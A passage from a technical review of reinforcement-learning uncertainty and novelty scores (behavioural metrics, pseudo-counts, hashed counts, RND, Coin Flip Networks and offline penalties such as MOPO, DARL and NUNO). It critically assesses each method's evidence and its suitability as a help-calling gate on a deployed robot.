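Staying near the data clearly helped, but learning the distance added little. On the hand tasks, PLOFF's whole advantage over plain distance comes from one dataset, in which a simulated hand moves a ball. PLOFF scored 107 on it, and plain distance scored 77. Averaged over the other 11 datasets, plain distance was slightly ahead. Dadashi and colleagues expect a learned distance to matter more with camera images, where plain distance is poor, but their robots received positions and velocities. They also checked that the learned distance grows with the noise added to a state or action. This tests whether the distance detects novelty, but not whether it predicts value error.

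### Collapse when rewards are rare

The distance between two states is at most the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ, so if all the rewards in the data are zero, every distance is zero. For example, a robot that is rewarded only for deliveries and has not yet made one would learn that all places are the same, and a gate using this distance would never trigger a call for help.

Milder versions of the problem are common. Dadashi and colleagues plotted their learned distance in a small maze with a single rewarded square and found that states far from the reward tended to merge. Feature vectors also sometimes grow without limit, which is the opposite failure. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes earlier fixes for both. Capping the length of the feature vectors prevents unlimited growth. To counter collapse,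 the designer can add an exploration reward, so that rewards are no longer constant, and can train the features to infer the agent's actions, as E3B does.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose another fix, TEB, in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*. TEB replaces the observed reward in the policy-dependent metric with a random draw from a network's predicted reward distribution, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Two independent draws with the same mean differ by 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ on average, so distances stay above zero even where all rewards are zero.

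This proves less than it seems to, because if σ is the same everywhere, the added 1.13σ is the same for every pair of states, including a state paired with itself. It then keeps the distances from vanishing but doesn't show which states differ. The guaranteed separation can also be very small. With TEB's lower limit for σ of 0.0001 and γ = 0.97, it is at most about 0.004. Nevertheless, on most of the three tasks where Liang and colleagues compared them, features trained with predicted rewards led to faster learning than features trained with true rewards, possibly because the predictor learns the sum of rewards over several steps, which spreads information about a rare reward to the states just before it.

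TEB also turns the metric into an exploration bonus. It measures each state's distance Φ(s) from an "anchor", the average predicted reward and next state in a training batch, and rewards the agent for moving away from it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Distance from an average is a crude measure of novelty, because an untried speed halfway between two familiar ones would count as the least novel.

TEB had the highest success rate on five of six robot-arm tasks with camera images and rare rewards, using three training runs per task. It reached 98% at pushing an object backwards, where the next best method reached 65%, and 93% at lifting an object out of a hole, against 76%. These are the best rates reached during training. The weight on the bonus varied by task, from 0.05 to 10. Removing either the metric-based features or the bonus hurt performance on most of the tasks in the ablation.

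Liang and colleagues also ran TEB in two-dimensional mazes without any reward. It covered 87% of one maze in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best of ten other methods, but in the hardest maze it led by only 47% to 46%. These results provide little evidence about behavioural distance. The agent received its coordinates directly, and Liang and colleagues did not train metric-based features, so the bonus mostly measured how far the agent was from its average position. Their theory does not explain the exploration either. They prove that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best, so without any other reward, all policies are equally good and an ideal learner would have no reason to explore. The coverage must come from something outside the proof, perhaps the anchor, which changes with every batch, or the short episodes of 50 steps.

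### A large test under visual distraction

Papers on behavioural metrics usually report higher rewards and attribute them to the metric, although most methods add other components at the same time. To separate the metric's effect from that of the other components, Luo and colleagues compared five metric-learning methods with two that learn no metric, SAC (a standard control algorithm) and DeepMDP (which adds to SAC a network that predicts rewards and its own next feature vector). The tests covered 370 combinations of simulated control task and distraction. Agents received either positions and velocities mixed with up to 128 irrelevant random numbers, or images with photographs, videos or random noise in the background.

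Luo and colleagues could not check the learned distances against exact ones, which are practically impossible to compute for tasks of this size. They used a proxy, the denoising factor:

DF = (N − P)/(N + P).

P is the average feature distance between two observations of the same underlying state with different distractions, and N is the average distance between two random observations. A perfect filter scores 1, and a score of 0 means that distractions move the features as much as a change of state does.

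To test the metric on its own, they let a SAC agent collect data in six tasks and trained a separate network with only the metric loss. Its features filtered out some of the distraction, but less than features trained only to predict their own next value. Adding the metric loss to this self-prediction generally did not improve the features further.

The returns follow a similar pattern. The table gives the average return, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, over the same six tasks with 32 irrelevant inputs at the highest noise level. The last column gives results when layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, is also applied to the features.

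| Method | Learns a metric | Return | Return with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR's results are weaker evidence for metric learning once DeepMDP is also given feature normalization, which SimSR already uses. SimSR also uses self-prediction, and its performance dropped sharply without it. RAP did best on images, but Luo and colleagues used its published settings, one of which, they note, "almost disables metric learning".

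In a test close to the new wallpaper case, the study trained agents with one fixed photograph in the background and then switched to a different one. All seven methods struggled. They did better with unseen background videos after training on moving backgrounds. Luo and colleagues prove that an exact bisimulation metric would ignore the change of photograph completely. The policy-dependent version ignores it only if the policy does, and training with a background that never varies doesn't teach a learned version to ignore it.

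None of this tests whether the features distinguish hazards from safe surroundings. If cables appear in one in a hundred observations, a network that merges them with clear floor scores almost as well on the denoising factor, because N averages over random pairs.

### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the robot's reward covers deliveries and collisions, and in building B the robot sometimes waits for the lift in front of a fire door. Waiting there earns the same reward as waiting anywhere else, so even an exact metric puts this spot at distance zero from a familiar one. More data would not help, because zero is the correct distance under the metric's definition. The value bound still holds, but only for values computed from the reward the designer specified.

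Ignoring differences that never affect reward is mostly an advantage for a penalty in offline learning. The penalty protects value estimates, and such differences cannot make a correct estimate wrong. Ignoring them keeps the robot from avoiding harmless actions. But a gate is meant to catch harm, including harm that nobody thought to put in the reward. A gate based on the same reward as the policy it monitors cannot be relied on to catch harm that the reward leaves out.

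A designer can narrow the gap by including more signals than the reward in the metric. The definition works equally well if r is a list of signals, such as contact force, wheel slip and distance to the nearest person, and the policy need not optimize any of them. However, the metric then covers only the harms those signals measure. Echchahed and Castro also describe a reward-free variant, action-bisimulation, which replaces the reward term with a measure of what the agent can control. This variant would keep objects the robot can push, but it could leave out a person who walks across the robot's path, as E3B's features could. A designer can also run a cruder distance alongside the behavioural one and stop the robot when either is high. The robot might then detect the fire door, but it would also stop for new wallpaper.

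## Exploration experiments with pseudo-counts and hashed counts

The simplest measure of how well an agent knows a state is N, the number of times it has visited that state. A bonus of β/√N, which is the elliptical score with one feature per state, has strong guarantees in small problems. It is useless on camera images because frames hardly ever repeat exactly, so almost every new state has a count of zero. Researchers have tried several ways to let similar states share a count, but they have mostly judged the results by how much reward the agent earns and have rarely compared the estimated counts with true ones.

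### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a density model, which gives each observation a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an observation x, and ρ′ its probability after the model trains on x once more. If the model simply counted N visits to x in n steps, then

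ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Any density model supplies ρ and ρ′, so one can treat N and n as the unknowns. The first equation gives N = ρn. Substituting this into the second gives n = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For a state seen once in 100 steps, ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, so N = 0.01 × 0.9802/0.009802 = 1, which matches the true count. For whole images, both probabilities are tiny, and N is close to one over the relative increase from ρ to ρ′. If training on one view of a corridor raises its probability by 25%, the pseudo-count is about 4, even if the robot has only seen similar views before.

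The formula estimates how much the agent has seen from how fast the density model learns. If the model has stopped learning, ρ′ = ρ, so the pseudo-count is infinite and every state looks familiar. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the ratio of pseudo-count to true count converges for each state under conditions that roughly require the learning rate to fall like 1/n. In one of their examples, the rate falls like n^(−2/3). The model's probabilities still converge correctly, but after a million steps a state with 10,000 visits has a pseudo-count of only about 100. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which extended the method to neural networks, also lists a decaying learning rate among the theory's requirements.

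Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones. By the end of the test, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong.

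The bonus still greatly improved performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many traps and few rewards. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million. Later agents have scored far higher. Bellemare and colleagues also changed the learning target, which helped with or without the bonus. In a test on 60 games with a different learner, the bonus reduced the number of games on which the agent failed to learn from 15 to 10.

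These density models worked on pixels. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a later version, by Martin and colleagues, that computes the density of features instead.

### Counting hash codes

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, use no density model. They turn each state into a short binary code and count how often each code occurs. Their basic method, SimHash, multiplies the state vector by a fixed random matrix with k rows and keeps the signs of the k results. Two states at an angle of θ degrees receive the same code with probability (1 − θ/180)^k. At one degree, this probability is 91% with 16 bits, 24% with 256 bits and 6% with 512 bits.

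Raw pixels are a poor basis for such codes, so Tang and colleagues tried two alternatives. One is a hand-designed summary of the average colours in each part of the screen. The other is a code learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They added noise to the compressed layer during training, which pushes its values towards 0 or 1 so that rounding loses little information.

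The table gives average scores after 50 million steps. The first four rows use the same learner. Each had five runs, except for the learned codes, which had three. The last row shows published results for pseudo-counts with a different learner.

| Bonus | Freeway | Frostbite | Gravitar | Montezuma's Revenge | Solaris | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 2,869 | 486 | 0 | 2,758 | 121 |
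| SimHash on pixels | 31.6 | 4,683 | 468 | 0 | 2,897 | 263 |
| SimHash on colour summary | 28.4 | 3,150 | 604 | 238 | 1,201 | 616 |
| SimHash on learned codes | 33.5 | 5,214 | 482 | 75 | 4,467 | 445 |
| Pseudo-counts | 29.2 | 1,450 | – | 3,439 | – | 369 |

Hashing improved most scores, but no single hash code was best on every task. The large gap between pseudo-counts and hashed counts on Montezuma's Revenge may have little to do with how well each method counts. The same pseudo-count bonus scored 3,439 when the learner reused old experience and 142 when it didn't. Tang and colleagues tested hashed counts with a learner that doesn't reuse old experience.

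They also tested SimHash on four simulated control tasks with rare rewards, including Mountain Car and a snake-like swimmer that gathers objects. The learner reached the goal on all four tasks with SimHash, but on none without a bonus. Compared with VIME, a more complex method that rewards information gained about the dynamics, SimHash did better on the swimmer, about equally well on Mountain Car and worse on a running robot.

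The score depends heavily on the length of the code. On Frostbite it was 3,326 with 16 bits and 4,683 with 256, but it fell to 1,117 with 512, well below the score without any bonus. The longest codes captured trivial details of the image, so every state looked new. On Venture, however, 512 bits gave the best score, 306, and 16 bits gave 0. A gate built on these codes would also be sensitive to their length, raising constant alarms if they were too long and none if they were too short.

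Tang and colleagues used Montezuma's Revenge to test which details an agent should count. They built a code by hand from the game's memory, including the room number and the player's position. An agent that counted states with this code scored 5,661. Adding the enemies' positions in the first two rooms cut the score to 1,672, because the agent could collect bonuses by watching enemies move instead of entering new rooms. Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers raised the score to 3,112. A safety monitor would still need to include the enemies, because they kill the player.

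Tang and colleagues saved computation by storing counts in small tables in which different codes can share an entry. Once their six tables of about a million entries each hold a million distinct codes, about 6% of unseen codes would appear to have been seen before. The tables made little difference to exploration on Frostbite, but a gate that relied on these counts would give no warning for any of those unseen codes.

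### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues published in 2019, does not count at all. Its score is the squared difference between a fixed random network g and a network u trained to copy it on the states the agent visits, averaged over K outputs:

(1/K) Σ(uᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))².

The error is small on inputs u has been trained on and usually larger elsewhere. How fast the error falls with repeated visits depends on the network and the training settings, so the score has no natural unit.

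In February 2026, Zanger, Wu and colleagues proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, when the networks are infinitely wide, half of the RND score above has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. UVU has the same relation to ensembles of value networks, whereas this result applies to ordinary prediction with fixed labels. The factor of one half arises because u and g are both random. Far from the data, they behave like independent draws with the same variance, so their difference has twice that variance.

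The theorem also shows how much a score can vary by chance. With one output, about a quarter of random initializations give a score below a tenth of its expected value. With 512 outputs, the score typically deviates from its expected value by about 6%.

Zanger and colleagues found a variant of RND that matches Bayesian inference, which ordinary RND does not. They replace g with a random function built from the gradients of u at the start of training. Each output's error is then an independent draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process, shifted to have mean zero. The kernel of this process, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. In a test with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, both versions of RND showed a gap from an ensemble that shrank sharply as the networks became wider.

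Feature learning is the main thing the infinite-width assumption leaves out. An infinitely wide network of this kind keeps the same kernel throughout training, so the variance of an ensemble does not depend on the labels. RND can therefore reproduce that variance without seeing any rewards, but it misses any disagreement in a real ensemble that comes from its members learning different features. Like the proof for UVU, this one assumes a fixed dataset, while an exploring agent's data change constantly. Zanger and colleagues leave the behaviour of ordinary networks as an open question.

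### The Coin Flip Network

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get counts from ordinary regression. At every visit to a state, their method draws a random sign, +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict it from the state. The sign is unpredictable, so the best the network can do is output the average of all the signs drawn there. After m visits, the square of this average has the expected value

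E[((c₁ + … + c_m)/m)²] = m/m² = 1/m,

because each sign squared is 1 and the products of different signs average to zero. With three visits, for example, the average is ±1 a quarter of the time and ±1/3 otherwise, and ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 1/9 = 1/3. The network predicts 20 signs at once and averages the squares, which still leaves a typical error of about 30% in 1/m for states with many visits. The square root of the result is the exploration bonus, approximately 1/√m.

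Unlike a density model, this network can train on batches of old data and needs no particular architecture. If the network is linear, its expected output is the square of the elliptical score without the λ term.

The basic version fails badly on states very different from the training data. Lobel and colleagues note that its output tends towards zero there, which corresponds to an enormous count. They fix this by adding a frozen random network, scaled so that the output for a new state starts near 1. The fix only works where training has not cancelled the random part, and the work on DEVOTE showed that training can also cancel it in gaps between the data.

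Lobel and colleagues measured the accuracy of the bonuses in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent saw only as images, while they recorded the true counts. After 100,000 steps, the Coin Flip Network's bonuses were close to the true 1/√N. RND's bonuses varied much more between states with equal counts and fell too fast for often-visited states. PixelCNN, a neural density model, produced bonuses on the wrong scale and gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. Results were similar in a taxi game with about 6,500 visited states. Such direct tests of the score are rare in this literature, but this one covers only states the agent had visited, and the states that matter most to a gate have a count of zero.

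The exploration tests covered nine tasks:

- On three tasks with a simulated Fetch robot arm, each at three levels of difficulty, the Coin Flip Network beat RND in six of the nine versions and tied in one.
- On a walking robot's maze and four tasks with a simulated hand, it beat a learner without a bonus every time and RND on four of the five.
- On Montezuma's Revenge, it did much better than a learner without a bonus but about the same as RND and PixelCNN.

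When Lobel and colleagues made the game's controls less reliable, the Coin Flip Network did better than RND, as the theory of count-based bonuses predicts. But the method needs more memory than it appears to. On Montezuma's Revenge it stored 20 million past states, and they reserved 160 GB of memory for it instead of the usual 16 GB. With a smaller store, the method could lose states that the agent had often visited and later treat them as new.

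### Counts on language-model features

Two answers from a language model rarely match word for word, so exact counts are as uninformative for text as for images. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MERCI, which attaches a Coin Flip Network to a second copy of the model and rewards lines of reasoning with low counts. MERCI sums the inverse counts along an answer before taking the square root, following the uncertainty Bellman equation. COPO, also from 2025, applies such counts to prompt-response pairs when training on human preferences.

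Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, use the same kind of count in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of partial solutions and favours branches with few visits. Ordinary counts treat two wordings of one idea as separate branches. They prove that, in a simple choice problem where each bad idea has m wordings, ordinary counts eventually lead to m times as much regret as counts shared across wordings. Replacing ordinary counts with learned ones in an already trained system raised average accuracy on five mathematics competitions from 29.0% to 32.8% for one model and from 63.8% to 66.5% for another. On seven question-answering tasks, the gain was only about half a point.

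The learned counts only loosely reflected meaning. The closeness of two branches' counts correlated at 0.25 to 0.36 with the similarity of their text embeddings. After 16 training updates on one branch, the counts of other branches rose by 5.5% if they used the same reasoning and fell by 3.2% if they used different reasoning. In the same study, adding MERCI's bonus to training raised accuracy without tree search by 1.9 points on both models. An entropy bonus, which uses no counts, raised it by 2.3 and 1.4 points, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that the counts are right.

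### Why a wrong bonus can still raise the score

In the grid world, RND tracked the true counts less accurately than the Coin Flip Network, yet the two agents earned similar returns as long as the controls were reliable. Exploration tolerates such errors because the agent keeps collecting data. If the delivery robot's bonus in the lift is 3/√N when it should be 1/√N, the robot needs nine times as many trips to bring the bonus down to the right level, which wastes time but still gets it there. An error in the overall scale matters even less, since designers choose β by trying several values.

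A gate on a deployed robot has no such correction. Suppose the gate calls for help when the score exceeds 0.2, which for an accurate 1/√N means fewer than 25 visits. If the score in the lift is a third of what it should be, the gate calls for help there only if the robot has been there at most twice. With a frozen network, the error stays the same every day. PixelCNN's error would be worse, because no threshold can separate one visit from 25 if both have the same score.

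High returns can also hide a score that is too low in some part of the building off the best route. A deployed robot may have to enter that part anyway.

### Counts as a penalty in offline learning

Offline learning also lacks this correction. Shen and Huang (2024), in *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the range of each action variable into intervals, count how often actions fall into each cell of the resulting grid, and lower the value of an action outside the data by an amount proportional to

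√(ln T / n′),

where n′ is the cell's count and T is the number of training episodes so far. They prove that, in a linear MDP, some multiple of this penalty bounds the error of a single backup. The proof requires sufficiently small cells and leaves the multiple unspecified, much like the constant in PEVI.

The description of n′ raises a more basic problem. It counts how often training has selected an action, and the penalty is meant to shrink in the later stages so that the policy can choose promising actions outside the dataset. Selecting an action during exploration produces a new observation, but offline learning collects no new data, so selecting an action repeatedly gives the agent no more information about it.

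The method, GPC-SAC, nevertheless scored well on D4RL. It averaged 78.5 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, the ensemble of ten value networks, and each round of training took 48 seconds instead of 179. It did even better in three two-dimensional mazes, scoring 134 on the largest, where PBRL scored 65. But Shen and Huang chose the penalty's weight and the length of training separately for each dataset. For one dataset, recorded from a running robot that moved at random, the listed weight is zero, which removes the penalty, yet GPC-SAC still had the highest score of the six methods.

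Grids also become impractical as the number of action variables grows. With 24 variables, even two intervals per variable give almost 17 million cells for every state. For simulated hands with 24 to 28 variables, Shen and Huang therefore used one interval per variable, so the count hardly distinguishes between actions within the range of the data. GPC-SAC scored lower than PBRL on two of the three hand tasks, using a pen (119 against 138) and a hammer (96 against 128), and slightly higher on the third, opening a door. Shen and Huang report returns for all of these tasks but do not compare the penalty with the actual error in the value estimates.

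## Offline reinforcement learning benchmarks with a distance penalty

On one dataset, GPC-SAC beat five other methods with its penalty weight set to zero. A method with a distance penalty can also earn a high return even if its uncertainty score contributed little, so benchmark results leave it unclear how much the penalty helped.

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Its locomotion logs come from a simulated one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The random logs come from an untrained controller and the medium logs from a partly trained one. Medium-replay logs contain everything the partly trained controller did while learning, and medium-expert logs mix its behaviour with an expert's.

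### When a penalty is safe

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out a condition under which subtracting a penalty gives a guarantee. Their learner fits a dynamics model to the log and then trains a policy on trips that the model simulates. The policy's return in the model can differ from its true return. The difference is γ times the discounted sum, over the states and actions it visits in the model, of

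G(s,a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_true[V(s′)],

where V is the policy's true value function. No value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in size, where r_max is the largest possible reward. Define the model's error at (s,a) as the most that its wrong prediction can shift the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. If u(s,a) is at least as large as this error, then |G| is at most u·r_max/(1 − γ). Training on the reward r − λu, with λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), therefore gives a lower bound: every policy's true return is at least its return in the penalized model.

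The policy that performs best in the penalized model has a true return at most 2λU below that of any other policy π, where U is the discounted sum of u along π's trajectory in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers π's return in the model by λU, and the model may also underestimate π's true return by up to λU.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99. The model predicts that the delivery robot always stays upright on a polished floor, but it actually falls one time in ten. The error is then 0.2 and λ is 99, so the guarantee requires a penalty of at least 19.8 for that step.

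The guarantee also requires u to be large enough at every state and action, including those with no data to check it against. A distance score can meet this condition if both the world and the model change gradually. If moving a distance d from a logged point changes the true next state by at most Ld and the predicted one by at most L̂d, the prediction error grows by at most (L + L̂)d. But nobody knows L in advance, and a thin film of water can greatly change the robot's next state while barely changing its camera image.

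Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of dynamics models, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and use the largest predicted standard deviation as u. They do not show that this score meets the condition. They acknowledge that it "lacks theoretical guarantees" and tune λ. A predicted standard deviation mostly reflects noise, not lack of data. In the test by Akgül and colleagues, MOPO's penalty was rarely as large as the error in the value target.

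The penalty raised returns even without meeting the condition that would make it a reliable bound. MOPO averaged 36.7 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the learner it modifies. The difference was largest on a task where a simulated ant had to run at a 30-degree angle after training on logs of ants running straight ahead. MOPO's return was 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO and 2,312 for the best logged episode.

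### DARL: nearest neighbours in random features

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *DARL*, replaced the ensemble's score with a distance. They start from the density of the logged data around a state-action pair. If the k-th nearest logged pair is at a distance R in a space of l features, a ball of radius R holds k of the m logged pairs, so the density is roughly k/m divided by the ball's volume. That volume is proportional to R^l. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants gives the score

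u = l·log R.

The features come from a two-layer network whose random weights never change, so stored distances stay valid throughout training. The network uses residual connections and spectral normalization to limit how much it distorts distances, and it has fewer than ten outputs, which keeps the neighbour search fast. But DARL's tests include a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, and the lower distance bound from residual layers can't hold when a network compresses that many variables into fewer than ten.

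In DARL, several value networks each predict a set of possible returns, and the learner pools these predictions, drops the highest ones and averages the rest. It drops more predictions when the score is higher, rather than subtracting the score from the reward. DARL still uses an ensemble to estimate values, although its score comes from a single network.

The size of the correction depends on how much the predictions differ. Suppose two networks each give five predictions for an untried speed of 3 metres per second, and the pooled predictions are 1 to 10. Their average is 5.5, and dropping the top four lowers it to 3.5. If all ten predictions are 5.5, dropping any number of them leaves the average unchanged, so a high distance score gives no protection when the networks all give the same wrong value.

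### Testing DARL's score

Zhang and colleagues first compared uncertainty scores on a toy problem with one state variable and one action variable. Two policies supplied the data, one choosing actions near +1 and the other near −1. DARL's score was low near both clusters and high in the gap between them. Neither a standard ensemble nor DUE, the deep-kernel method with spectral normalization, separated familiar from unfamiliar regions.

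They attribute DUE's failure to its Gaussian output, which they think cannot represent two clusters. This explanation is doubtful, because DUE remained uncertain in a gap between data when van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it. The comparison also uses distance from the data as the correct answer, which favours a score that measures distance.

A second test added random noise to the hopper's logged actions. DARL's score rose noticeably at a noise scale of 0.1. The ensemble did not respond to noise that small, and dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, gave almost the same score at every noise level.

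The plot shows each score divided by its median at the lowest noise level, so that all the methods fit on one plot. If the logarithmic score was also divided this way, its apparent sensitivity depends on the units of distance. For example, the logarithms of 1.1 and 3 differ by a factor of about 11, but multiplying both distances by ten reduces that factor to 1.4. The test shows only that larger changes to an action produce higher scores, and does not compare the scores with any error in value.

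On 15 locomotion datasets, DARL's average score was 79.6, with six training runs per dataset. CQL averaged 70.2, and TD3+BC averaged 66.8. TD3+BC is the closest comparison because DARL trains its policy the same way, by maximizing value while imitating the logged actions. The imitation, called behaviour cloning, already keeps a policy near its data without any uncertainty score.

The results with the simulated hand are weaker. DARL averaged 15.2 over eight datasets, compared with 14.6 for CQL. Its lead came from one of the two datasets in which the hand twirls a pen, and DARL scored below 4 on all of the other six.

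In an ablation, removing the score-dependent dropping lowered returns on many datasets, though not on the expert and medium-expert ones, where returns were already near the expert's. On two datasets, dropping very few or very many predictions for every action also hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues did not test dropping the same moderate number for every action, so the gain may come from dropping some predictions rather than from using distance to decide how many.

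The score is cheap to compute. Building the search index took less than a minute, and DARL trained at 91% of CQL's speed.

### Does the nearest-neighbour score match the elliptical one?

According to DARL's theorem, DARL's score in a linear MDP estimates the elliptical penalty, which PEVI's guarantee covers. The two scores are related, but not closely enough for the guarantee to transfer to DARL. If N data points lie in a small region around an input, the local density is proportional to N, so DARL's score there is −log N plus a constant. With one feature per region, the elliptical score is about 1/√N. DARL's score is then twice the logarithm of the elliptical score, plus a constant.

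The two scores therefore rank regions in the same order in this case, but they differ in size, which matters because a penalty has to be at least as large as the error. Going from 100 samples to 400 lowers the elliptical score by 0.05, and going from 10,000 to 40,000 lowers it by 0.005. DARL's score falls by 1.39 both times. DARL's score can also be negative, and it goes to minus infinity if the k nearest neighbours match the input exactly.

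With general features, the elliptical score and the nearest-neighbour distance can even rank inputs differently. For the robot that drove at 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, the elliptical score is lower at the untried speed of 1.0 than at the two familiar ones, while the nearest-neighbour distance is zero at the familiar speeds and positive at 1.0.

DARL's corollary bounds how far the policy falls short of the best one, and this bound contains the elliptical penalty, not the nearest-neighbour score. DARL fixes its features before training, which satisfies an assumption of PEVI that most deep methods violate. But PEVI also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features, and nothing suggests that this holds for DARL, which uses fewer than ten random features.

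### NUNO: a dynamics model whose noise grows with distance

Koprulu, Djeumou and Topcu (2025), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Uncertainty-Aware, Offline RL*, removed the neighbour search and the ensemble of dynamics models. Their method, NUNO, learns one model of the form

ds = f(s,a)dt + (σ(s,a) + h(u(s,a)))dW.

The function f gives the predictable part of the motion, and dW is random noise. The network σ models the environment's noise, and h adds more noise as the distance-aware score u rises, up to a fixed maximum. The model can therefore predict a narrow range of next states near the data and a wide range elsewhere.

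The score is a small network trained to have a value and slope close to zero near the logged points, and to curve upwards there in all directions. These aims conflict where data are dense. If two logged points are closer together than the radius within which the score must rise, it cannot be zero at both and also rise from one to the other, so training produces a compromise. There is no proof of how the score behaves far from the data.

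Koprulu and colleagues prove a lemma, but it is about a simpler score, the average distance to all the data. This average is convex, and following it downhill from outside the data leads towards the data's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every logged point. A penalty based on this average would keep a policy in or near the hull.

The hull includes the gaps between clusters, such as the untried speeds between the robot's drives at 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. Koprulu and colleagues designed the learned score to avoid this weakness. The learned score separated the clusters in three two-dimensional examples, but the lemma does not apply to it.

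NUNO uses the score u in two ways during policy training. It subtracts λu from each reward, and it adds up u along each simulated rollout and cuts the rollout off if the total passes a threshold. The threshold comes from the totals for logged sequences of the same length, so it adapts to each dataset. The cutoff is similar to a gate, except that it stops simulated rollouts.

NUNO's dynamics model does not use an ensemble. Its policy learner is SAC, which usually trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, but the paper does not specify how many value networks NUNO trains.

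### Where NUNO's advantage comes from

NUNO averaged 83.8 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, the ensemble method that samples next states to estimate the spread in value. The lead comes entirely from the three random datasets, where NUNO averaged 51.2 and MOBILE 29.7. On the other nine, MOBILE averaged 96.7 and NUNO 94.7.

Koprulu and colleagues tuned NUNO's penalty weight λ separately for each dataset, choosing from 0.001, 0.1 and 1. The best value on all three random datasets was 0.001, and they note that NUNO practically does not penalize the agent at this setting. On two of the three, they also chose the loosest available threshold for cutting off rollouts.

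They then replaced u with σ, the model's estimate of ordinary noise, in both the penalty and the cut-off. The average score on the random datasets fell only from 51.2 to 46.9, still far above MOBILE's. The distance-aware score u is therefore not the main reason for NUNO's advantage on these datasets.

A better dynamics model is a more likely explanation for NUNO's results. In the model, position changes at the rate given by velocity, and an action's effect on velocity is proportional to the action's size, with a correction for whatever this leaves out. On most datasets, NUNO's predictions over many steps were much more accurate than those of an ensemble without this structure.

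The same replacement gives the best evidence for the distance score, u. On the medium-expert datasets, where λ was 1, using σ instead of u cut the half-cheetah's score from 97.0 to 10.5 and the walker's from 113.2 to 48.3. The hopper's score hardly changed. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the choice of score clearly mattered. But σ is a weak baseline in simulators with little noise, and u was not compared with an ensemble's disagreement or with plain distance to the nearest neighbour.

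The headline scores also favour NUNO in two ways. First, they average each run's highest score during training, and an operator with only a log cannot tell when a run reaches that score. Second, NUNO received the true reward function, while a version that had to learn the rewards averaged 82.4. However, MOBILE trained for three times as many steps.

On NeoRL, a similar collection of datasets logged from more cautious controllers, NUNO averaged 70.6 and MOBILE 60.7. The best λ was again 0.001 on three of the nine datasets.

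### A curved distance

GELATO, the method in Tennenholtz and Mannor's *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), penalizes a state-action pair by its average distance to the five nearest logged pairs. To measure distance, GELATO trains an encoder, which turns a state-action pair into a feature vector, and a decoder, which predicts the next state from that vector. The distance between two pairs is the length of the shortest path between their feature vectors, where a step counts as longer the more it changes the decoder's prediction.

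Unlike straight-line distance between features, this distance followed the route through the doorways in a grid of four rooms. It is related to the learned pseudometric in PLOFF but depends on predicted next states, not rewards.

GELATO had a higher return than MOPO on seven of nine D4RL datasets, and a higher return than a version of itself that used straight-line distance on eight. It also did better than both kinds of comparison in simulated driving, where the shortest paths curve more. However, GELATO lacks both main advantages of a single-model score, because it has an ensemble of decoders and computing the paths made it about five times slower than using the decoder's predicted variance.

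### Using the score to control imitation

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, use uncertainty to decide how strongly a policy should imitate the log. Their method, TD3-BST, trains a network to reproduce the logged action when given a logged state and action, and to fail when given a random action. The accuracy of the reproduction gives a certainty M between 0 and 1. The policy then maximizes its value minus

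(e^((1 − M)/μ) − 1)·(a_π − a)²,

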